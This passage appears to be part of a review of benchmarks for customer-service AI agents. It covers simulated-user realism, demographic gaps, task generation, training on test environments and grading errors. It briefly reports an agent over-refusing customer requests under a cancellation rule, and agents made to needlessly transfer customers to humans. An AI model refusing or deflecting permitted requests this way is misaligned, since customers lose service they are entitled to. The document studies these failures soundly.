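Part of the gap may instead come from mistakes people make when they play a role. Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the user alone for 62% of them, compared with 40% of failures with simulated users. Some of these mistakes are realistic, since real customers do give wrong order numbers. But only someone playing a role can misread an instruction to return an air purifier. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-5 judge how well each participant played the part and keeping only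 the conversations that passed. When a researcher checked GPT-5's judgements, 34 of the 36 conversations it had accepted were good.

Four of the simulators were models that other teams had trained specifically to imitate people or play characters. With all four, by contrast, the agent did worse than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a simulator is realistic, because the agent also fails when a simulated customer forgets what to ask for.

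### What the index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four scores describe the user's messages: their style, how much information they contain, how the user handles clarification, and how the user reacts to errors. Each is the average of several measures, such as the share of polite messages. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

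100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal values give 100. GPT-4o gets 48 for politeness (49.0% against 15.3%) and 7 for short messages (1.0% against 29.0%).

Another score compares the agent's success rates. The team sorts the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculates a calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success with simulator − success with people|

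Grouping the tasks prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With a simulator, an agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, but with people it succeeds on 80% and 40%. The average is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 10 percentage points. The index uses 100 minus this error.

The sixth score measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's. People filled in a questionnaire after their conversation, and the model rated the same conversations. The index is the unweighted average of all six scores.

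| Part of the index | People against other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Information in messages | 97.9 | 86.6 | 73.7 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.2 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 73.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 72.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators, was still 16.7 points away from people. About 42% of that gap comes from communication style and only 4% from success rates. Some of the style differences can hardly matter to an agent. For example, one measure is the share of messages that contain a dash, which was 59% for GPT-5 mini and 1.7% for people in a smaller test.

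A simulator can also do badly on the index and still produce realistic success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a calibration error of 8.6 points, almost the same as the 8.1 points between groups of people, but scored only 61.9 on the index. Calibration error is therefore the first thing to check when judging whether a benchmark's scores are realistic. The index is more useful to developers who train agents on simulated conversations, since an agent might learn to rely on customers who write in full sentences.

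Newer and more capable models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

### Whom do simulated users represent worst?

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether simulators represent some groups better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. The US participants identified as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Each participant worked through four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The team removed names and moods from the task instructions so that participants could write naturally.

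With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50%. These are the results with participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group in all four countries:

| Participants | Calibration error, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |

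Simulated users matched real people least closely for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and for Indian participants. Among US participants of all ages, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for Standard American English speakers and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap grew to 19 percentage points, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant.

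The agent called the right tool with the wrong details in 39% of AAVE speakers' tasks and 25% of Standard American English speakers' tasks. Race and dialect coincided completely in the study, so it can't show that dialect caused the errors. But a shop that tested its agent only with GPT-4o playing the customer would have expected 50% success and would not have noticed that one group of customers fared much worse.

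The simulation errs in both directions, which the average doesn't show. On tasks the agent had never solved with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of US participants. On tasks it had solved 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with 39%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderately difficult ones look easier.

The finding about hard tasks is probably exaggerated. The team ran each task five times with the simulator and used those runs both to sort the tasks by difficulty and to measure the simulator's success rates. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time (0.8^5), so it can end up in the 0% group. The agent would then do better on the "hardest" tasks even if the test were repeated with the same simulator. The same effect makes tasks at the 100% level look too easy. It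 can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but each level has only three tasks. The comparison between groups of participants doesn't have this problem, because every group is compared with the same simulated results.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator behave more like a person by changing its prompt. In a test with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, they told the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

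| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and less talkative at the start, as intended, but it also became far too uncertain and showed even less emotion. The calibration error rose by more than half, so the agent's success rates became less realistic.

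Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to limit its politeness. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. In a separate test, they gave the simulated customers local names and home cities, which improved the fit for India by 7.9 points but worsened it for Kenya by 8.6. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since there were 18 tasks with five runs each. After the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level. They take this as evidence that prompts matter, but some tasks would have moved even with an unchanged prompt.

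### Learning from human conversations

Newer methods use recordings of real people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the kind of model that plays the user. A language model first learns to continue text by many different writers. Developers then train it further to be a helpful assistant with one consistent voice. Nearly all simulators use the finished assistant, but Kang and colleagues use the version from before the assistant training.

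They describe this earlier model as a mixture of personas. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next message and z the kind of person who might be writing. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The model in effect samples a plausible writer for the conversation, then a message that writer might send. Later training narrows the range of writers to something like a single assistant.

In one example, a travel-planning dialogue opens with the other side asking how the user is. The human said they were alright and thanked them, and the earlier model replied in almost the same way. The assistant model immediately asked for recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Assistant models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, while people averaged 0.9.

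The earlier models can drift off topic and lose track of what the user wants in a long conversation, which would be a serious fault in a benchmark with a fixed answer key. Kang and colleagues propose a tandem, in which the earlier model writes several possible messages and an assistant model picks one without rewriting it. This kept nearly all of the variety. They compared wording and types of message, but didn't test whether an agent would succeed as often with the tandem as with people. They also note that it is hard for both kinds of model to "unknow" things. This matters for τ²-Bench's telecom customers, who are supposed to be confused by terms that any language model understands.

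*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) does measure success. Its method, CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings), turns a recorded conversation into a list of numbers representing how the user behaved. A second model translates the numbers into written instructions, which any simulator can use together with examples from similar conversations. The system creates new users by generating lists of numbers that resemble those of real people. CUE learned from about 170,000 conversations.

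Kantharuban and Mueller compared it with other methods on 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. One of these methods, RealUserSim, writes personas based on real conversations. The agent's overall success rate with people was 61%, and the table shows how far its rate with newly generated users was from that figure.

| Model playing the user | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE |
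|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points | 32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 31 points | 12 points |

CUE nearly halved the error with Gemini, made no real difference with GPT and increased the error with Llama. Yet with all three models, a judging model found CUE's users harder to tell from people than users without a persona. More realistic wording therefore doesn't guarantee more realistic success rates.

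The paper also tests whether CUE can reproduce individual outcomes. CUE received the complete human conversation, and the simulator then attempted the same task in that person's manner. The simulator was only modestly better than chance at predicting whether the agent would succeed, with a best score of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. The same model scored 0.56 without any persona.

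Some other personas made the simulator worse at following its script. With Gemini as the user, the share of failures caused by the user differed from the human share by 63 percentage points under RealUserSim, 12 with no persona and 6 with CUE. A benchmark that adopted such personas without checking for this would penalise agents for the simulated user's mistakes.

### Do agents keep their ranking?

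A biased simulator can still be useful for comparing agents. If it adds ten points to every agent's score, their ranking stays the same. A fixed simulator also makes tests repeatable and is cheaper than using people. In Dou, Galley and colleagues' *SimulatorArena* (2025), a maths tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with a detailed simulator.

But the bias may differ between agents. If the simulator supplies an order number in its first message, that greatly helps an agent that gives up too early, while an agent that is good at getting the number out of a vague customer gains nothing from this skill.

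Dou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on rankings. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants, on maths problems and document writing. They then measured how well a simulator's conversations reproduced the order of the human ratings, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With a plain simulator, the correlation was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of the user, including habits such as message length and ways of giving feedback.

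So the simulators got the order roughly right, and the profiles helped. But the correlations are based on 27 averages, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, so they partly reflect which tasks are hard. On the writing tasks, people rated all the assistants about the same except for two weak ones, so much of the agreement may come from recognising those two. Dou and colleagues also extracted the profiles from the same conversations that the simulator was meant to match. None of the assistants had to use tools or obey an operator policy.

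For τ-bench tasks, the human studies can't show whether agents would rank in the same order with real people as with simulated users, because each study used a single agent. Participants interacted only with GPT-5.2 in Zhou and colleagues' study and only with GPT-4o in Seshadri and colleagues'. Kantharuban and Mueller reuse the GPT-5.2 conversations and state that they did not test rankings. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated users. The five simulators they tested stayed in almost the same order, which suggests that the index is fairly stable but doesn't test the order of agents.

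Changing the simulator can change an agent's score, by up to nine points for the same GPT-4o agent in Seshadri and colleagues' retail test. It can also reverse a close ranking, as it did for the top two agents in τ-Emotion-Bench. A lead of a few points with one simulator is therefore weak evidence that an agent would also do better with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

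## How are tasks produced, and can more be generated?

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful over time, because models improve until they pass nearly all of them and developers can train on public tasks. A benchmark stays useful longer if its builders can add new tasks, with working checks, without writing each one by hand. Developers may also want to train agents in the same environment, which raises separate problems.

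The hard part of making a task is keeping the instruction, database, policy and answer key consistent. If the simulated user Nora Lind is told to request an exchange for the largest steel kettle in stock, the database must contain one, the policy must allow the exchange, and the answer key must list that kettle and no other.

### Writing tasks by hand

Yao and colleagues wrote τ-bench's tasks by hand and refined them using trial runs of a GPT-4 Turbo agent, which they acknowledge may have introduced a bias. They could fix only the ambiguities that this agent ran into, so an agent that asks different questions may run into others. They were also more likely to keep wording that happened to suit GPT-4 Turbo.

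*AutoGym* (2026), which describes a way to generate environments for agents, says that hand-made environments take a lot of work to extend and can't be targeted at a particular model's weaknesses. *A Matter of TASTE* adds that writing a story first and then working out the tool calls produces an arbitrary selection of tool combinations. But a person can invent a case like Mei Davis's, where two reasonable requests can't both be granted and the customer wants to know the value of each.

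### Combining faults

For the telecom part of τ²-Bench, Barres and colleagues wrote small faults, which a program combines into tasks. Each fault has initialisation functions that cause the problem, solution functions that repair it, and assertion functions that test whether the final state is right.

John Smith's "No Service" task, for example, combines two faults:

| Step | Function | Is the phone connected? |
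|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Turn airplane mode on | No |
| Initialisation | Unseat the SIM card | No |
| Solution | Turn airplane mode off | No, the SIM card is still loose |
| Solution | Reseat the SIM card | Yes |

The only assertion is that the phone's service status is "connected". Before accepting a task, the program runs the initialisation and solution functions and confirms that the assertions hold at the end, and that the task isn't solved until every solution function has run. This proves that each task has a solution and that none of its faults is superfluous. Smith's complaint fits any combination of service faults, so a new combination doesn't need a new story.

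Faults that exclude each other belong to the same group, and a task can take at most one from each group. If m groups contain n₁, n₂, …, n_m faults and all groups can be combined, then

number of possible tasks = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_m + 1) − 1

The "+ 1" counts the option of choosing no fault from a group, and the "− 1" removes the task with no faults. Three groups with two, one and one faults give 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 tasks. Even with only one fault in each of the telecom domain's 15 groups, the formula would give 32,767 tasks, but the program produced 2,285, presumably because each type of complaint uses only some of the groups.

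The benchmark uses 114 of the 2,285 tasks, chosen to balance the types of complaint and the number of faults. Each task has two to nine faults, and 72 of the 114 have at most four. The number of faults is only a rough guide to difficulty. The service tasks average 3.1 faults but need only 2.3 actions, perhaps because some end with a transfer to a human.

Generating another thousand telecom tasks would take almost no work, but adding another domain would still take a lot. Barres and colleagues used language models to draft the telecom database, tools and policy, then corrected the drafts by hand. They say that extending the benchmark to new domains still relies heavily on human experts.

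### Building trips from requirements

TRIP-Bench's program starts from data on 40 cities, with more than 80,000 hotels and 400,000 restaurants, and generates about 10,000 outline trips with cities, dates and group sizes. It then adds requirements from about 40 categories, such as hotel price or type of cuisine, which the team expressed in more than 80 different ways. The program can't insert a fault and later remove it, because a trip has no single repair.

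Shen and colleagues wrote two functions for each expression e. The generator G(e) returns the set F of everything in the database that fits. The validator V(e, i) checks whether a single item i fits, and returns 1 if it does. To combine requirements, the program first takes the overlap of their sets and then runs every validator on what remains:

C₀ = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ F_n

C = all items i in C₀ for which V(e, i) = 1 for every requirement e

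Suppose a traveller wants restaurants with at least 4.5 stars that cost no more than 100 yuan per person. If 600 restaurants meet the first requirement and 2,000 meet the second, perhaps 150 meet both. The program keeps the task only if the number of items that meet both requirements reaches a minimum of four to ten per day of the trip, or 16 to 40 for a four-day trip.

To produce the changes of mind, a language model writes chains of up to three versions of a requirement, each stricter than the last, such as a hotel within 10 km of the centre, then 5 km, then 3 km. The program drops an early version if most items that meet it also meet the later one, because the agent would usually have nothing to change. For tasks in which a request becomes impossible, the program picks chains in which nothing satisfies the current version but the previous version is feasible.

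This method gives a weaker guarantee than τ²-Bench's, because there can be enough suitable hotels and restaurants but no schedule that fits their opening hours and the travel times. Shen and colleagues therefore used a model and manual review to look for unrealistic combinations. They also sampled complete plans and checked by hand whether the problems in them could be repaired.

### Easy scenarios and missed faults

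A generator can only produce tasks that can be built from its parts. Every customer in τ²-Bench's telecom tasks complains about service, data or picture messages, so none calls about a bill, although the company's records include bills.

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) compared τ²-Bench's hand-written shop and airline tasks with scenarios that a language model generated from the policy and tool descriptions. For each domain, the model extracted 30 requirements and wrote three scenarios per requirement: an ordinary one, an edge case and one with a difficult but honest customer. Generating all 180 scenarios cost $2.31.

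The same shop agent, based on a GPT-5.6 model, passed 42% of 48 hand-written tasks and 86% of 50 generated scenarios. The airline rates were 50% and 88%. One likely reason for the gap is that each generated scenario is built around one requirement, while a hand-written task often combines several. The grading also differs, because a language model judges the generated scenarios that have no end-state check.

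Yadav then damaged the agent on purpose, with seven faults at the airline and two in the shop, and ran everything again. A set of tasks detected a fault if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the fall excluded zero. The table shows the change in pass rate, in points:

| Domain | Fault | Hand-written tasks | Generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
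| Airline | The 24-hour cancellation rule is missing | +6 | −4 |
| Airline | One rule says "can" instead of "cannot" | −6 | 0 |
| Airline | The cancellation tool is missing | +4 | −8 |
| Airline | A tool parameter has a new name | −12 | −10 |
| Airline | The agent always transfers the customer to a human | +2 | −14, detected |
| Airline | The agent gets only the first 40% of the policy | −14 | −2 |
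| Airline | The agent sees only the last four turns | +8 | +4 |
| Shop | The exchange tool is missing | +2 | −2 |
| Shop | The agent always transfers the customer to a human | −17, detected | −10 |

The hand-written tasks detected none of the seven airline faults, and the generated scenarios detected one, the forced transfers. In the shop, only the hand-written tasks detected the forced transfers, and neither set detected the missing exchange tool. Each method made one detection, so the study doesn't show which is better. Each task ran only once, so chance could move the hand-written pass rates by about 15 points, and the 14-point fall with the shortened policy therefore didn't count as a detection.

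The missing cancellation tool shows why an average can hide a serious fault. A fault can lower the score only on tasks that it affects and that the agent used to pass. If there are b such tasks in a set of N, then

largest possible fall in the pass rate = b / N

Seven of the 50 hand-written airline tasks need the cancellation tool, and the agent passed three of them when it had the tool. Removing the tool could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 3/50, or six percentage points, which is below the ten-point threshold. Without the tool, the agent failed all three, but its total passes rose from 25 to 27 because more of the other tasks went from fail to pass than from pass to fail.

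Yadav recommends scoring the tasks that need the missing tool separately. On these, the pass rate fell by 43 points for the hand-written tasks and 67 points for the generated scenarios. The 43-point drop is probably an overestimate, because in three further runs of the seven hand-written tasks, the intact agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts, all on the same task.

The 90 generated airline scenarios also never tested the 24-hour cancellation rule, which 13 hand-written tasks involved. The agent did significantly better on those 13 tasks without the rule, because with it the agent had been refusing too many requests.

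The forced transfers were hard to detect partly because end-state grading cannot distinguish a needless transfer from a correct refusal. Scores on the generated shop scenarios did not fall when only the final database was checked, but they fell by 20 points, enough to detect, when the language model was the only judge. However, the same model served as the agent, the simulated customer and the judge, so all three may share blind spots.

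### Starting from the tool calls

*A Matter of TASTE* chooses the tool calls before the story, the reverse of the usual order. A simple statistical model generates sequences of tools one step at a time. It is more likely to pick a tool that often follows the previous few in sequences that a language model has labelled plausible, and less likely to pick one that often follows them in implausible sequences, such as changing a booking after cancelling it. For each domain, the method samples 2,000 sequences of up to 15 calls, groups similar ones and takes one from each group.

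It measures similarity by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights counts as 0.33 of an edit, because the tools do similar jobs. Replacing a tool that reads data with one that changes it counts as a full edit. A language model then writes a customer and database records for each chosen sequence. To check that the task can be solved, another agent attempts it with the correct tool calls as a hint, in shuffled order and with some details missing.

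The resulting benchmark, τ^c-Bench, has as many airline and telecom tasks as τ²-Bench and one fewer shop task, but it requires more than twice as many distinct tool combinations. Gemini 3 Flash passed 82% to 94% of the τ²-Bench tasks, depending on the domain and the user simulator, but only 28% to 61% of the new ones. According to the paper, this suggests that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation instead of robust ability. But the method also makes customers vaguer and less cooperative and adds misleading records, so the drop doesn't show how much the new tool combinations contributed.

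Yadav's generated scenarios were much easier than the hand-written tasks, whereas these generated tasks are much harder. The difficulty of generated tasks evidently depends on what the generator is designed to produce.

### Training in the test environment

An environment that can check an agent's work automatically can also reward the agent during training. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes generated tasks that can be used to test agents, collect successful runs for a model to imitate, and supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

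Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on tasks from TRIP-Bench's generator. To get examples for the models to imitate in supervised fine-tuning, they ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on about 120,000 generated inputs, but only about 500 plans were fully correct. After three rounds of error messages, about 9,000 passed, and the team kept the best 3,000. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 7,040 samples.

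The usual approach in reinforcement learning is to reward the agent once, at the end. Their method, GTPO, rewards every user turn. If the plan is feasible, the basic reward r_t for turn t is the share of applicable constraints it meets, and otherwise it is zero. But a good plan from an early turn would keep earning high rewards later, even if the agent did nothing useful. GTPO therefore rewards the improvement:

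d_t = r_t − r_(t−1)

Suppose one attempt meets 80% of the constraints after the first turn and 80% after the second, while another goes from 40% to 70%. The first attempt has the better plan, but its second turn gets 0 and the other attempt's second turn gets 0.3. GTPO then compares each turn's reward with those for the same turn in other attempts, and strengthens the behaviour that did better than average. (The full method also rescales each constraint's results across turns before it computes r_t, and treats an infeasible previous turn differently.)

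| Qwen2.5-32B | Easy, loose | Easy, strict | Medium, loose | Medium, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| After GTPO | 49% | 21% | 40% | 5% |

The trained model did better than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 42% on the easy tasks and 16% on the medium ones under loose scoring with thinking turned on. Shen and colleagues didn't test the trained model on the hard tasks, which are often too long for it to process.

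The paper attributes a substantial rise in fully correct plans to the reward for improvement, but the evidence is thin. In tests with a smaller model, adding the reward raised the strict score on the 100 easy tasks from 10% to 13%, while a version with neither the reward nor the rescaling of constraints scored 12%.

### Generating tasks from an agent's mistakes

A fixed set of training tasks also wears out. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the agent attempts each task several times and learns from the difference between its successes and failures. If all attempts succeed or all fail, it learns little or nothing. With eight attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed result is

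1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

This is 99% when p is 50%, but only 34% when p is 95% or 5%.

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps generating tasks during training to match what the agent can currently do. When the agent has mastered a task, a language model writes a harder one about the same rule. When the agent has never solved a task, the language model finds the step where it fails and writes an easier task about that step. When the agent succeeds only sometimes, the language model looks for the mistake behind the failures and invents new customers likely to prompt the same mistake.

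In one banking example, a customer with three accounts asks the agent to check the fees for cash withdrawals, and the agent finds most of the errors but misses one. In the new task, another customer with three accounts starts by pointing out one obvious error, and the agent fails if it corrects only that error.

Before a task enters training, a program runs the correct tool calls in the environment, and a language model checks the task against the policy. In the main banking run, 97 of 114 attempts to generate a task passed these checks. The table shows the share of trials that the trained agents passed on test tasks that SENTINEL never used for generation:

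| Domain and model size | Test tasks | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO on fixed tasks | After SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 27 billion parameters | 40 | 48.3% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Bank, 9 billion | 40 | 39.2% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| Shop, 4 billion | 40 | 75.8% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Airline, 4 billion | 20 | 68.8% | 76.2% | 81.2% |

SENTINEL scored highest in all four settings, but its margins over GRPO are small. Each banking or shop score comes from 120 trials, so a difference of five percentage points is only six trials. Wang and colleagues saved each model repeatedly during training and reported the version with the highest test score, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they would on new tasks.

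The larger banking model scored 58.3% after training on 486 generated tasks that didn't target the agent's mistakes. It scored 60.8% with SENTINEL, which used only 78 generated tasks along with the original ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that what the tasks target matters more than how many there are. The result fits this conclusion, but the two scores differ by only three trials.

### What a score means after training

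Training tasks can differ from test tasks and still have a lot in common with them. An agent trained on the 2,171 telecom tasks that τ²-Bench generated but doesn't use would probably see every fault in the test many times. It could learn to take each customer through the same list of repairs, from airplane mode to the SIM card, and pass many test tasks without diagnosing anything. Its score would show that it can handle these faults in new combinations, but would give little evidence of how it would handle other faults.

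The same score from an agent without such training would be better evidence of general skill at technical support, so the two scores don't belong in one ranking without a label showing which agent had the training. The same applies to TRIP-Bench, where the trained Qwen model had practised with the generator's requirement categories and checks, and Gemini 3 Pro presumably hadn't.

Training and test can also share a user simulator. In SENTINEL, Kimi-K3 plays the customer in both and also writes the new tasks. An agent may therefore learn habits that work with customers played by Kimi-K3 but not with other customers.

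Training and testing overlap most when they use the same tasks. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) uses τ-bench's 50 airline tasks both to build training conversations and to test the agent in new conversations. It labels this a "seen-task" setting and doesn't present it as generalisation to new tasks. For τ²-Bench, it uses the official split, which reserves 40 shop, 20 airline and 40 telecom tasks for testing.

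Shen and colleagues give τ²-Bench no credit in their "Scalable" and "Trainable" column. That rating was hard to justify for telecom, which had a task generator from the start, and it is now out of date. The documentation in NVIDIA's package of τ²-Bench describes an interface for reinforcement learning and separate training and test tasks for every domain. It tells developers who only want to evaluate an agent to use the complete set of tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of developers who also train on the benchmark.

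Better evidence of general skill comes from training in one environment and testing in another. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports a 7.4% improvement on τ²-Bench's shop tasks after training in a different simulated business. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models in automatically built environments and tested them on several existing benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 25.3 to 30.1 on τ²-Bench and from 7.7 to 16.0 on VitaBench. These gains are smaller than the 17 points GTPO added on TRIP-Bench's easy tasks, though the models and starting points differ too much for a direct comparison. The smaller gains, however, can't have come from learning the test generator's list of faults or requirements.

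## How often is the verdict on a task wrong?

Yao and colleagues checked τ-bench's tasks by hand before publishing them, but later audits found faults in about half of the 50 airline tasks. These faults cause false failures, where an agent that acted correctly scores 0, and false passes, where an agent that acted incorrectly scores 1. Simulated customers who depart from their instructions also cause wrong verdicts, but only in some runs, whereas a faulty answer key affects every run of its task.

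### Four kinds of fault

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every shop and airline task in τ-bench by hand for *SABER*, their paper presenting a safeguard for agents. Most of the examples below come from that review.

| Fault | Example | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer key | The key exchanges an office chair for the identical chair, which the shop's policy forbids | An agent that follows the policy fails |
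| Ambiguous user instruction | The customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two, and the key accepts only one | An agent fails if the customer picks the other card |
| A check that a wrong run can pass | The correct result is an unchanged database, and the key requires no information in the messages | An agent that never replies passes |
| A valid solution missing from the key | The key books a flight with no bags, although three free bags would also suit the customer | An agent that adds the free bags fails |

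An incorrect answer key can cause both kinds of wrong verdict. In one airline task, Ethan Martin's flight was delayed, but he didn't want to change or cancel his booking. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation, yet the key included a $150 certificate. An agent that followed the policy therefore failed, and one that issued the certificate passed.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that incorrect answer keys limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on shop tasks, which means the keys were wrong for about 15 airline tasks and 9 shop tasks. An agent can still exceed these limits if it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote an incorrect key.

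They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions too vague. A vague instruction doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. If the simulated customer picks one of two credit cards at random, a perfect agent still passes half of its trials. But it passes four trials in a row only one time in 16, so vague instructions lower pass^4 much more than the success rate.

Some of the corrections probably never affected a verdict, so the number of corrected tasks is somewhat larger than the number of tasks with wrong verdicts. In one airline task, the team removed two flight searches and a calculation from the answer key because they had nothing to do with the customer's request. Searches and calculations don't change the database, so an agent could already pass without them.

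### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It scored 6% on τ-bench's shop tasks and 38% on its airline tasks, higher than the 35% that the GPT-4o agent scored on the airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' original test.

The empty agent passes when the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow one, because the correct final database is then the same as the initial one. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that only agents with the skill a task is meant to test can solve it. They distinguish task validity from outcome validity, which requires that a positive verdict means the agent succeeded.

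These tasks do catch an agent that gives in to the customer, because it changes the database and fails. But they make the total score hard to interpret. An agent that scores 60% on the airline tasks has passed 30 of the 50. Those 30 could include all 19 that the empty agent passes and only 11 of the other 31, or none of the 19 and 30 of the other 31.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the graders more systematically. They mainly study software that writes graders automatically, but they first had to find out which existing graders they could trust. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks from the benchmark's repaired 2026 release, they built several artificial runs from the correct actions in the task's key. These included the reference solution, an empty run, near-misses that leave out one step or change one value slightly, and equivalents that add something harmless,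 such as an extra look-up.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grader accepted every correct run and rejected every wrong one | 89 (61%) |
| It rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 (23%) |
| The empty run passed the database check | 24 (16%) |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the graders caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. They may catch a different share of real agents' wrong runs, because real agents may make cruder mistakes than these artificial ones, or different ones.

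All 24 tasks in the last row are airline tasks. One of them also requires certain information in the agent's messages, but the other 23 have no further check, so an agent that does nothing passes them. That agent would score at least 46% on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, compared with 38% on the original version.

Repairs may explain part of this increase. Once the certificate is removed from the answer key for Ethan Martin's task, an agent that never answers him leaves the database in the correct state. Correcting a false failure can therefore allow a false pass, unless the task also checks what the agent tells the customer.

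No grader rejected an equivalent, but this is only weak evidence that false failures are rare, because the equivalents only make harmless additions to the reference solution. None ends in a different but equally acceptable state, such as a booking with three free bags.

The banking tasks show how a change to the environment can make end-state grading stricter. The shop and airline databases don't record whether the agent checked the customer's identity, but in the banking tasks the agent must record that it has done so. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took a successful run for a customer called Yuki Nakamura and removed only the call that makes this record and its result. The customer still gave her date of birth and address in the conversation, but the grader rejected the run.

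### When experts read the same runs

Another way to find wrong verdicts is to have people judge what agents did. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, which shares its main title with the paper by Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen. Three experts read the complete records of 496 runs on four benchmarks and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. This took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run.

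Besides τ²-Bench, they examined BFCL v4, which tests function calls, and two benchmarks with large collections of tools, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Runs | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Final database, actions and statements to the user | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Function calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A language model compares the answer with a list of facts | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
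| LiveMCPBench | A language model judges by criteria that it also writes | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All four | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

The overall rate of 18.5% depends on how many runs came from each benchmark, so the rate for each benchmark is more useful. Each of these rates describes only one agent, such as Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-Bench, and another agent might run into other faults.

Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench, eight were false failures and three were false passes. Almost 10% of the verdicts were wrong, but because the errors partly cancel out, the official score is five passes, or about 4.5 percentage points, lower than the experts' score.

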